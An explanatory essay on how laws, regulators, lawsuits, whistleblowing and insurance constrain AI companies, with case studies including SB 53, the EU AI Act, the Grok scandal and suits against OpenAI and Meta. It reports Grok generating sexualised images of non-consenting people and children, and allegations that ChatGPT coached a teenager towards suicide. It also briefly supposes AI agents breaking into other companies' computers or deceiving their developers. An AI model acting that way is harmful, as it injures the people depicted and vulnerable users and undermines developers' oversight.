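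Both sides could be partly right, since sharing information with outsiders can be both a breach of confidentiality and a sincere attempt to warn people. SB 53 would help the three only if they had also made a protected report that contributed to their dismissals. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats then asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. They also wanted OpenAI to maintain a pause on its models until independent oversight existed.

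### The cord on Toyota's production line

Whistleblower law helps after an objection has failed, but Toyota gives its workers a way to act sooner. Any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line, and nobody may punish them for it. A pull first brings a team leader, and the line stops only if the two can't fix the fault before the car reaches the end of that work area. Most pulls therefore cause little disruption, so workers needn't be certain before they pull.

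Rosenbacke and colleagues want similar protection for anyone who challenges a decision at an AI company. It would work there only if several conditions were met.

A cord that let AI employees stop a launch, as car workers can stop an assembly line, would work only if employees could see the fault. A car worker can see a missing bolt, but many AI employees can't see the test results for a model they are helping to launch, and those who can may disagree about what the results mean. The cord would also have to cover decisions made long before the launch, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

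A stop would have to cause little disruption at first. Pulling the cord might pause a training run or a launch for 24 hours, during which a named manager would have to answer the objection in writing. Only a serious unanswered concern would lead to a longer stop. Without such a filter the system would soon collapse, because a company of 3,000 people who each pulled the cord once every two years would get about four pulls a day. The pause has to come before any irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), which people can copy within minutes.

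The promise not to punish anyone is the hardest part to make believable. Toyota's workers pull the cord so often that doing it doesn't mark anyone out as a troublemaker. A researcher who delayed a flagship model would quickly become known throughout the company. Managers could wait six months and then find another reason to dismiss her, or they could give her dull work. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that an independent supervisor keep objectors' names out of the public record. A company could also have someone outside management review any dismissal or demotion of a person who had recently pulled the cord.

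Written rules help staff who object by giving them something to cite. Twitter's security staff could cite an FTC order when they resisted an instruction from Elon Musk. An AI engineer could cite her company's framework in a similar way if it makes precise commitments instead of saying what the company "may" do.

### When staff want to go faster

All this assumes that employees want more caution than their managers. But many of the OpenAI staff who forced Altman's return in 2023 stood to gain from a planned share sale.

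In another invented example, an employee owns $4 million of her company's shares. If she expects a safety delay to lower the share price by 5%, she expects to lose $200,000, perhaps as much as a year's salary. A disaster that ruined the company would cost her the whole $4 million, so she also has a reason to be cautious about harms that would soon hurt the company. But she has a reason to hurry when the harm would fall on strangers or come after she had sold her shares.

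Shares can also deter employees from criticising their company, as OpenAI's old exit terms did, particularly if the company is private and controls when they may sell. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 lets its staff sell to the public once any restrictions on sales after the listing have ended. They can then criticise the company without risking most of their wealth. Until they sell, they can see from the share price each trading day how investors react to a delayed release.

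## Regulation: disclosure duties, inspections and penalties

A chief executive can rewrite his company's safety framework or overrule the staff who cite it, but he has no such power over the law. Still, the law will change his decision only if he has enough to lose by breaking it and somebody is likely to find out.

Governments mainly use three tools. Disclosure duties make a company publish information or send it to officials, inspections let officials check for themselves, and penalties make a breach expensive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader in the earlier model gives no weight to harm (w = 0) and gains 100 by releasing a product early. He waits only if he expects to lose more than 100 by doing so.

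| What the law provides | Chance of a penalty | Size of penalty | Expected penalty | Business lost through bad publicity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fine | 0.1 | 300 | 30 | 0 | releases |
| A fine twice as large | 0.1 | 600 | 60 | 0 | releases |
| A fine and inspections | 0.4 | 300 | 120 | 0 | waits |
| A fine and a duty to publish | 0.2 | 300 | 60 | 50 | waits |

Doubling a fine doesn't deter executives who expect to escape it nine times out of ten. Inspections work by raising the chance that they get caught. A duty to publish lets journalists, customers and staff detect some violations, and customers and staff can also punish the company by leaving. But these executives will write the vaguest report the law allows, and they have little to fear from it if nobody checks it.

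### Random inspections in California

Safety agencies usually inspect a workplace after an accident or a complaint. Injuries would often fall at that point even without an inspection, so a comparison with other workplaces can be badly misleading (*OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary*, 2014). California's workplace safety agency, however, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the agency had not picked.

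Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because an inspection can lead a company to record injuries more fully. They found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close, but with about 400 pairs they could have missed a small effect.

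This is stronger evidence than any of the studies linking injuries to a chief executive's background, because inspections were assigned at random. The effect is similar in size to some of the effects in those studies. For example, workplaces run by generalists had 12.7% fewer injuries, but they may have differed in other ways.

Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. That is a large extrapolation from one state, but if it is even roughly right, many employers had been losing money by leaving hazards in place. Greed would have been a reason to fix the hazards, so these employers probably hadn't noticed them or hadn't got round to it. Inspections may therefore work as much by helping well-meaning managers as by frightening callous ones.

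The result may not carry over to AI companies. A factory inspector knows that a saw needs a guard, but experts still disagree about which tests would prove an AI model safe.

### One press release and 210 inspections

In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing a press release whenever it fined a workplace more than a set amount, generally $40,000. It sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020). A company fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first fine was publicized. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used that cutoff to study how other employers nearby responded.

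OSHA issued press releases about companies fined above a cutoff. Workplaces in the same industry and within five kilometres of a company fined just above the cutoff had 73% fewer violations at later inspections than those near a company fined just below it. Injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

Employers seem to have feared that their own workers would demand changes or leave after reading about dangers at a similar plant. The effect could therefore be weaker where unions have lost power and local newspapers have closed, as the American Economic Association notes in its summary of the research. AI researchers rarely belong to a union, but they can change employers easily and follow news about their industry closely, so bad publicity might influence their employers too.

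Publicity cannot replace inspections. OSHA could issue a press release only because an inspector had found a violation, and readers could trust it because the agency had written it. Most of the new AI laws, by contrast, require companies to write their own reports.

### The chemical industry's voluntary code

A leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Five years later the main American chemical trade association introduced Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practices that its members had to adopt. In its early years nobody outside the companies checked whether members followed the code, and the association did not punish those that didn't.

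*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of a voluntary industry code and found that members were improving more slowly. It concluded that such a code is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the group's reputation while leaving the expense to others. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds that the companies with the worst records may have the most to gain from joining, a problem known as adverse selection.

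The whole industry was getting cleaner at the time, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. An industry representative told the student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, that a modernised management system had since replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King later said that voluntary programmes that work commonly have impartial checks of this kind and face the threat of government regulation (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*).

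Until 2026, the safety frameworks of American AI companies were much like Responsible Care in its early years. Each company wrote its own and could break or rewrite it without being fined. The comparison is imperfect, because companies did sometimes follow their frameworks even when this set them back, as when OpenAI paused work on Astra. Emissions are also easier to compare than the risk of a rare catastrophe, which might go unseen for years at careful and careless companies alike.

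### What the law now requires of AI developers

California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | developers above the same two thresholds | all providers of such models in the EU; safety duties start at about 10²⁵ operations |
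| Main duties | publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model | much the same, plus filings with a new state office | document the model; the largest must also test for severe risks, reduce them and guard against theft |
| Serious incidents | report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | report within 72 hours | report "without undue delay" |
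| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | state attorney general | state attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Fines made public by early December 2026 | none | not yet in force | none |

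AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds that Illinois has passed a similar law. It argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

The American fines are tiny for the companies concerned. If a month's head start is worth $100 million to a developer, even a certain fine of $1 million won't change its decision. In Europe, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, so a leader with w = 0 would wait if he thought the chance of that fine was more than one in six. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and the company can't avoid such an order by paying.

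SB 53 relies more on information. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), companies know most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design the safeguards, makes them disclose the evidence and has public bodies check their claims. Large developers must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months, how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These reports matter because a company may use a dangerous model for months before releasing it.

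A law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise little. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI denied this, saying it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and called its wording ambiguous. The dispute became about how to interpret a document that OpenAI had written and could amend, rather than whether the model was safe.

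The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A developer whose AI agents broke into another company's computers might not have to report it if nobody was hurt, unless the agents had also deceived the developer in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe. Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. The European code of practice is stricter here and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

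Most large developers have signed that code, which explains how to comply with the EU Act. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the law. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later, but has left the duties for general-purpose models in place.

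Some critics think lawmakers conceded too much before the American laws took effect. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53, which lost safety and liability provisions before becoming law.

### Grok and the undressed photographs

SB 53 did nothing to stop a scandal that was under way when it came into force, because sexual images are not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. At the end of 2025, users of X found that they could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to undress the person. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly. Computer Weekly cites an analysis by the research group AI Forensics of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of these people looked like women.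 The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images of children.

The episode is a good test of outside pressure, because no shareholder or director could overrule Musk.

| Date in 2026 | Governments and regulators | The company |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, asks X to explain | |
| 9 January | | limits image generation to paying users |
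| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | restricts the editing of images for all users |
| 26 January | European Commission opens an investigation | |
| 3 February | Britain's data protection regulator opens an investigation; French police search X's Paris offices | |
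| 14 October | Ofcom moves to deciding whether X broke the law | has by now tightened its age checks |

The company took nine days from Ofcom's first contact to restrict the feature for everyone, including paying users. *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (Muvija M, 2026) reports that Ofcom called the change "a welcome development" but kept its case open. Nobody had fined the company by then. Indonesia and Malaysia had immediately cut off users' access to the feature, British politicians were discussing a ban, and most of the public was disgusted. Because these pressures coincided, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (PoliticsHome, 2026) reports that Musk accused the British government of wanting to suppress free speech, so a sudden change of heart is an unlikely explanation.

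Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within about three weeks, after X promised better safeguards. But in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that had still found explicit AI images on the platform. Ofcom had planned its own tests for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October, Reuters reported findings that Grok was still making sexualised images of people, even when the user wrote that the person had not consented. Ofcom said it had found that some users could see pornography on X without proving their age. It dropped that part of the case after X fixed the age checks, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

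Those age checks are the clearest example of a regulator changing the product. Ofcom had tested for a specific fault and found it, and the company could fix it without giving up a feature that Musk valued.

Gaps in the law limited what Ofcom could do, regardless of its effort. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the British act covers images people share with one another on X. The act generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. If those images are pornographic, the only duty is to keep children from seeing them. Ofcom therefore could not investigate how the separate Grok app created illegal images. It can ask a court to block a site, but it described the legal bar as high and didn't expect to do so routinely.

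The EU's Digital Services Act should have worked earlier, because it requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and reduce them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, although the company had built it into the platform. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Although X had a duty to disclose risks, no official made it correct the reports in time.

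By early December, nearly eleven months after the first formal investigation began, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had fined the company over Grok. Such delays are normal. The Commission opened a case against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in April 2024 and announced preliminary findings in December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It still has to hear Meta's defence before it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

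Slow penalties can still produce changes. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for other breaches of the same act, and in July 2026 it accepted X's proposed remedies, as Lecourrier.vn's *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports. But a leader deciding on a launch this week may care little about a fine three years away. An EU ban on AI tools for making nude images of people without their consent takes effect in December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that another ban will help much if regulators don't enforce the ones they have.

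### Who knows enough to regulate

Regulators often depend on the people they regulate, as the US Federal Aviation Administration depended on Boeing's staff to certify the 737 MAX. AI regulators have a similar problem, because the companies own the models, hold the test results and can pay people who understand the models far more than a regulator can.

By the time Ziosi and colleagues published *Trust but Verify*, one of the writers had gone to work for the California office that receives incident reports, another was at Anthropic, and an adviser to the project had joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, and the state gained from one of them, but they also mean that officials may be supervising former colleagues or future employers.

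A regulator can reduce its dependence by demanding documents and questioning people under oath. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing material and privacy policies. Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company was presenting its share sale to investors. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) adds that people at other AI companies also received such demands.

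The FTC is using its old power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it doesn't need a new AI law. Disclosure duties make that power more useful, because a company that has to publish its safety measures can be caught misdescribing them. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking an existing order, such as the one it imposed on Twitter.

*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. A safety regulator exists to make companies redesign unsafe models, but Anthropic's worry is reasonable if the FTC lacks the expertise to know which changes would help. An agency built to police misleading advertisements may push companies to word their claims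 more carefully, which costs less than making their models safer.

### When governments change their minds

Politics also affects enforcement. The FTC opened this investigation under the same leadership that had cancelled its order against the AI writing service Rytr. A company can't easily predict what such an agency will punish, and may decide that good relations with the White House matter more than a better safety programme. Vergnolle says the American government is pressing European officials to scale back enforcement against American platforms, and thinks the Grok case will show whether they give in.

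The state laws may not last either. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order could not cancel those laws by itself, but Congress could. A bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would block state and local laws on the development of AI models for three years, in exchange for a federal framework. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that nobody has formally introduced the draft.

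Companies have a fair argument for a single national rule, because differing state definitions and deadlines can add paperwork without adding safety. A federal law with real inspections and large fines would also constrain a leader indifferent to safety far more than SB 53 does. But if Congress blocked the state laws and replaced them with only weak duties, developers would have even less to fear from American law. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress begins.

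## Lawsuits, damages and insurance

California can fine an AI developer at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but damages have no such limit. A family can also sue over a harm that no regulation mentions. In theory, liability turns other people's losses into the company's own costs, so even a leader who gives no weight to harm (w = 0) acts as if he cared about it.

In practice this works only if someone can trace the harm to the product and the victims sue and win. The damages must also be large compared with the profit from the harmful conduct, and the company must be able to pay them.

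### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under this formula, a defendant was careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the chance of that harm. If a $2 million test would remove a 1% chance of $500 million in harm, it would prevent $5 million in harm on average, so a company that skips it is negligent. If the company ran the test and caused the harm anyway, it would owe nothing.

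Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, even if the maker was careful. The victim still has to prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. When the complaint is about design, strict liability works much like negligence, because courts often decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its benefits.

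The choice between strict liability and negligence matters most when courts don't know what good care looks like. Under negligence, a court can't fault a company for skipping a safety test that nobody outside the company has thought of. Strict liability gives the company a reason to develop that test, and to hold back a product that stays dangerous even with every known precaution. Negligence is more lenient toward careful developers, but it requires a jury to decide what counts as careful testing of an AI model, which experts still disagree about.

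### When the harm is larger than the company

Neither rule can make a company pay more than it has. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. Suppose a company worth $10 billion wants to release a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and a safeguard would remove the danger.

| Harm in a disaster | Expected harm to others | Company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
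| $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $100 million |

Once the harm passes $10 billion, the company's expected loss stops rising. If the harm would be $100 billion and the safeguard costs $300 million, the safeguard is well worth its cost to everyone else. But the company would be spending $300 million to avoid an expected loss of $100 million, so a leader who thinks only about money won't buy it. Higher damages won't change that decision, because the company would be bankrupt either way. If victims can prove their case only half the time, the expected loss falls to $50 million.

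The largest AI companies are worth far more than $10 billion. But much of that value is based on expected future profits and could vanish after a disaster, and victims could collect only what was left.

### What parent companies did when the law shielded them

Industrial pollution provides evidence that companies respond to such limits. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent company does not have to clean up a subsidiary's pollution just because it owns and controls the subsidiary. The parent is liable only if it ran the polluting plant itself or abused the legal separation between the two companies. Some lower courts had already protected parents about this well, but others had held them liable more readily, so the ruling changed the law much more in some parts of the country than in others.

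Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries in the two kinds of area before and after the ruling. A national trend, such as cleaner technology, would affect both groups, so it wouldn't explain a difference between them. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection. The factories don't seem to have increased production, but they invested less in controlling pollution. In an earlier version of the paper, Akey and Appel estimated that the factories were 12% to 25% less likely to take certain steps to reduce it.

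The method assumes that emissions in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. If so, this is better evidence than most studies of chief executives, because a court changed the law for many companies at once and no board chose the timing. The effect is fairly small. Companies kept most of their pollution control after a legal threat ended, so regulation, reputation or the managers' own standards must have sustained it.

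A later ruling, in a 2008 case about the company Apex Oil, had the opposite effect. It made it harder for companies to shed certain clean-up duties in bankruptcy, which left less money for their lenders. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) reports that borrowing became more expensive for the companies concerned, and that pollution fell among financially troubled companies that released the chemicals covered by the ruling. Lenders who stood to lose money had a reason to press for lower emissions.

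### The Character.AI case

Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. It blocked most suits over social media for decades. Lawyers for young users now sue over how a product works instead of what people say on it.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer killed himself. She alleged that the company had built characters that passed for real companions and offered them to children without proper safeguards. Section 230 protects companies from liability for what their users post, so it is an awkward defence for a company whose own chatbot writes the answers. Character.AI argued instead that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its chatbots' output.

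The judge rejected the free speech defence and let most of the claims go ahead, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes. She was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage, and she allowed the product claims only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle this case and several others on undisclosed terms, so no appeal court has decided whether the defence works.

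### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They say ChatGPT drew him away from his family and coached him towards suicide. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement first. The family's lawyer wants a jury to decide whether OpenAI and Sam Altman "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

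The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* makes claims under both liability rules, alleging a faulty design and a failure to warn under each. If the jury thinks OpenAI took reasonable care, the family can still win by proving that the product was defective. The defendants also include Altman personally, as well as ten employees and ten investors whom the family has yet to identify. Holding investors liable would bypass the limit in the table above, but courts very rarely make shareholders pay.

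OpenAI's main defence is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its reply that ChatGPT had told Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. Both claims could be true even if the product was badly designed, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still do harm in the rest of the conversation.

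No jury had heard the case by early December 2026. A San Francisco judge coordinated the state cases in February and put them on hold until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to make a separate case over two deaths wait for the state cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

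Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states followed in October, so nine state courts are due to consider many of the same allegations. Bernard and Hendrix add that a proposed class action accuses OpenAI of taking children's data, and that Iowa's complaint includes a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. That count could show whether consumer law applies to an accident during a test, before a company has sold anything.

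### Two juries against Meta

A Los Angeles jury was the first to rule on the design of social media. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley in court, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven, and later developed depression and a distorted view of her body. Her lawyers blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters.

Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the companies, in their defence, pointed to medical records of abuse at home and to a therapist who had never noted social media as a factor. On 25 March 2026 the jury found that the apps were a "substantial factor" in the harm, which was enough under the law even if they were not the only cause.

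The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) gives Meta's share of the punitive damages as $2.1 million and YouTube's as $900,000. Meta owes 70% of the total, or $4.2 million. Its 2025 revenue was $201 billion, which is about $4.2 million every eleven minutes.

The verdict matters because about 2,000 similar cases were pending. If each cost Meta $4.2 million, the total would be $8.4 billion. Many would surely fail, and some come from school districts with quite different losses, but the calculation explains why defendants began to settle. TikTok and Snap had settled with Kaley before her trial. *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial* (Patton, 2026) reports that YouTube reached a confidential settlement in June, a month before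 the next trial. By August, TikTok was finalising settlements in three more cases, according to *TikTok Finalizing Trio of Settlements in Addiction Litigation* (Claims Journal, 2026).

Meta and YouTube have appealed. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that their lawyers had asked throughout the trial whether the evidence strayed into what Section 230 protects. The question is serious because infinite scroll does little harm without upsetting content, so an appeal court could decide that the claim was about content after all.

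A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about the safety of its platforms. In August the judge added $567 million and ordered changes to the product. According to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026), the changes include warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, or about three hours a day. Meta disagrees with the verdict.

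### The settlement with the states

Dozens of states sued Meta in 2023. Four of them went to trial in Oakland in August 2026, and Meta settled in the second week, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify, without admitting wrongdoing. The agreement limits teenagers to two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, and they can lift the limit only with a parent's permission. It also blocks their use of the apps from midnight to 6 a.m., except for direct messages, and hides like counts by default.

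Meta will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years. It will pay another $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar limits and pay matching amounts, according to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). These totals include a separate deal with Texas, which AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) counts with the main one. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026), the daily limit will drop to one hour and last ten years instead of five if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube all adopt comparable terms.

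That clause addresses the problem in the earlier table on racing and waiting. If only one platform restricts teenagers, they may just move to a competitor. Meta has agreed to stricter limits and a larger payment if its competitors face the same, though it saves $5.3 billion if they refuse.

The settlement payment alone would probably not have made Meta redesign its apps. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, calls it a fraction of Meta's yearly revenue, and the guaranteed part comes to about 0.6% of that revenue a year. A fairer comparison is with what Meta earns from young people. Harvard researchers estimated that Instagram took in about $4.8 billion from American users under 18 in 2022, roughly four times the guaranteed yearly payment, although that figure is revenue, not profit, and most of it didn't depend on harmful features. California's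 attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the money mattered far less than the reforms (Smalley (2026), in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion*).

Critics think the reforms leave out too much. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jennifer King of Stanford University, who points out that the settlement leaves infinite scroll in place. Meetali Jain, whose organisation Tech Justice Law represents families suing OpenAI, says the deal relies too heavily on parents.

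### Which changes the lawsuits caused

All four companies changed their products after somebody sued them, but all four had made some changes before.

| Company and suit | Before the suit | After the suit | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, October 2024 | 2024: helpline message when a user mentions self-harm | October 2024: notice after an hour's use; December 2024: separate model for teenagers; March 2025: reports for parents; November 2025: no open-ended chat for under-18s | September 2025: FTC inquiry; October 2025: California law on companion chatbots and a Senate bill to ban them for minors |
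| OpenAI, August 2025 (Raine) | August 2025: reminders to take breaks | September 2025: parental controls; January 2026: software that estimates users' ages | August 2025: wide press coverage; September 2025: FTC inquiry and Senate hearing |
| Meta, October 2023 (states) | July 2021: private accounts by default for new users under 16 | January 2024: less content on self-harm for teenagers; September 2024: Teen Accounts; October 2025: stricter content settings; August 2026: settlement terms | from September 2021: leaked research; September 2024: House committee vote on a child safety bill |
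| YouTube, 2023 (Kaley) | August 2021: autoplay off by default for under-18s | August 2025: age estimation in the United States; January 2026: parents can limit short videos | state laws on children's use of social media |

Character.AI announced its first new measures on the day Garcia sued. OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued, and released them about five weeks later. The companies very probably acted when they did because of the suits. But each suit also brought newspaper coverage of a child's death, and an article without a lawsuit might have had much the same effect.

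Other changes were timed more closely to legislation. Character.AI's announcement that it would end open-ended chat for minors came a year after Garcia sued and one day after senators introduced a bill to forbid such products. Meta launched Teen Accounts the day before a House committee took up a child safety bill. No one can tell how much either company was responding to the threat of lawsuits and how much to the threat of new laws.

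The clearest effect of litigation is the settlement of August 2026, because the states negotiated its terms line by line and a judge approved them. But James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media gave half the credit for it to a bill pending in California. Some of the terms only require Meta to keep doing what it already did, such as making teenagers' accounts private. Those terms still matter, because Meta could have dropped the voluntary protections whenever they cost too much and must now keep them for years.

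### Who pays

Insurance can weaken the deterrent effect of lawsuits. When shareholders sued the directors of Boeing and Meta, insurers paid the settlements, so the directors lost almost nothing. Companies have a harder time passing on the costs of harm to users. Meta expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion for its settlement with the states, which suggests that it wasn't counting on insurers to pay most of it.

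The law also makes companies pay some costs themselves. California does not let insurers cover punitive damages or harm that the insured wilfully caused. Meta's insurers have argued in court that they don't have to defend the company against claims like Kaley's, because the plaintiffs complain of deliberate design choices and ordinary liability policies cover accidents. If that argument succeeds, companies will have to pay a larger share of the costs themselves when the harm is more deliberate.

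Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. These clauses mostly affect businesses that use AI, such as a shop with a chatbot. AI developers, by contrast, struggle to find enough cover at any price. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had at most $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, that one source thought the true figure was much lower, and that the company was considering setting investors' money aside for claims.

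Insurers can spread the cost of ordinary accidents because they happen independently of each other. A single fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims in the same week, which would make the cost harder to spread.

Insurance can also make companies safer. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American insurer founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it covered because preventing explosions reduced the claims it had to pay. For this to work, an insurer has to recognise good safety work and charge less for it. If a careful AI company would pay $20 million for a policy and a careless one $50 million, the careless company could save $30 million by improving. If the insurer can't tell them apart, both pay the same, and the careless company has less reason to improve because the insurer now bears much of its risk.

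The closest evidence is discouraging. The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who sell and buy liability insurance for directors and found that insurers charged riskier companies somewhat more but hardly ever monitored them or made them change. A few new firms test AI agents before insuring them, but nobody has published data on whether their customers have fewer accidents. Insurers also have too few past claims to know which safety measures deserve a discount.

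### Does liability come too late?

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI after his death, which no award can undo. Liability protects later users if the company expects to have to pay again. This is good enough for most products, but it fails for a catastrophe so large that it would leave no solvent company or working court.

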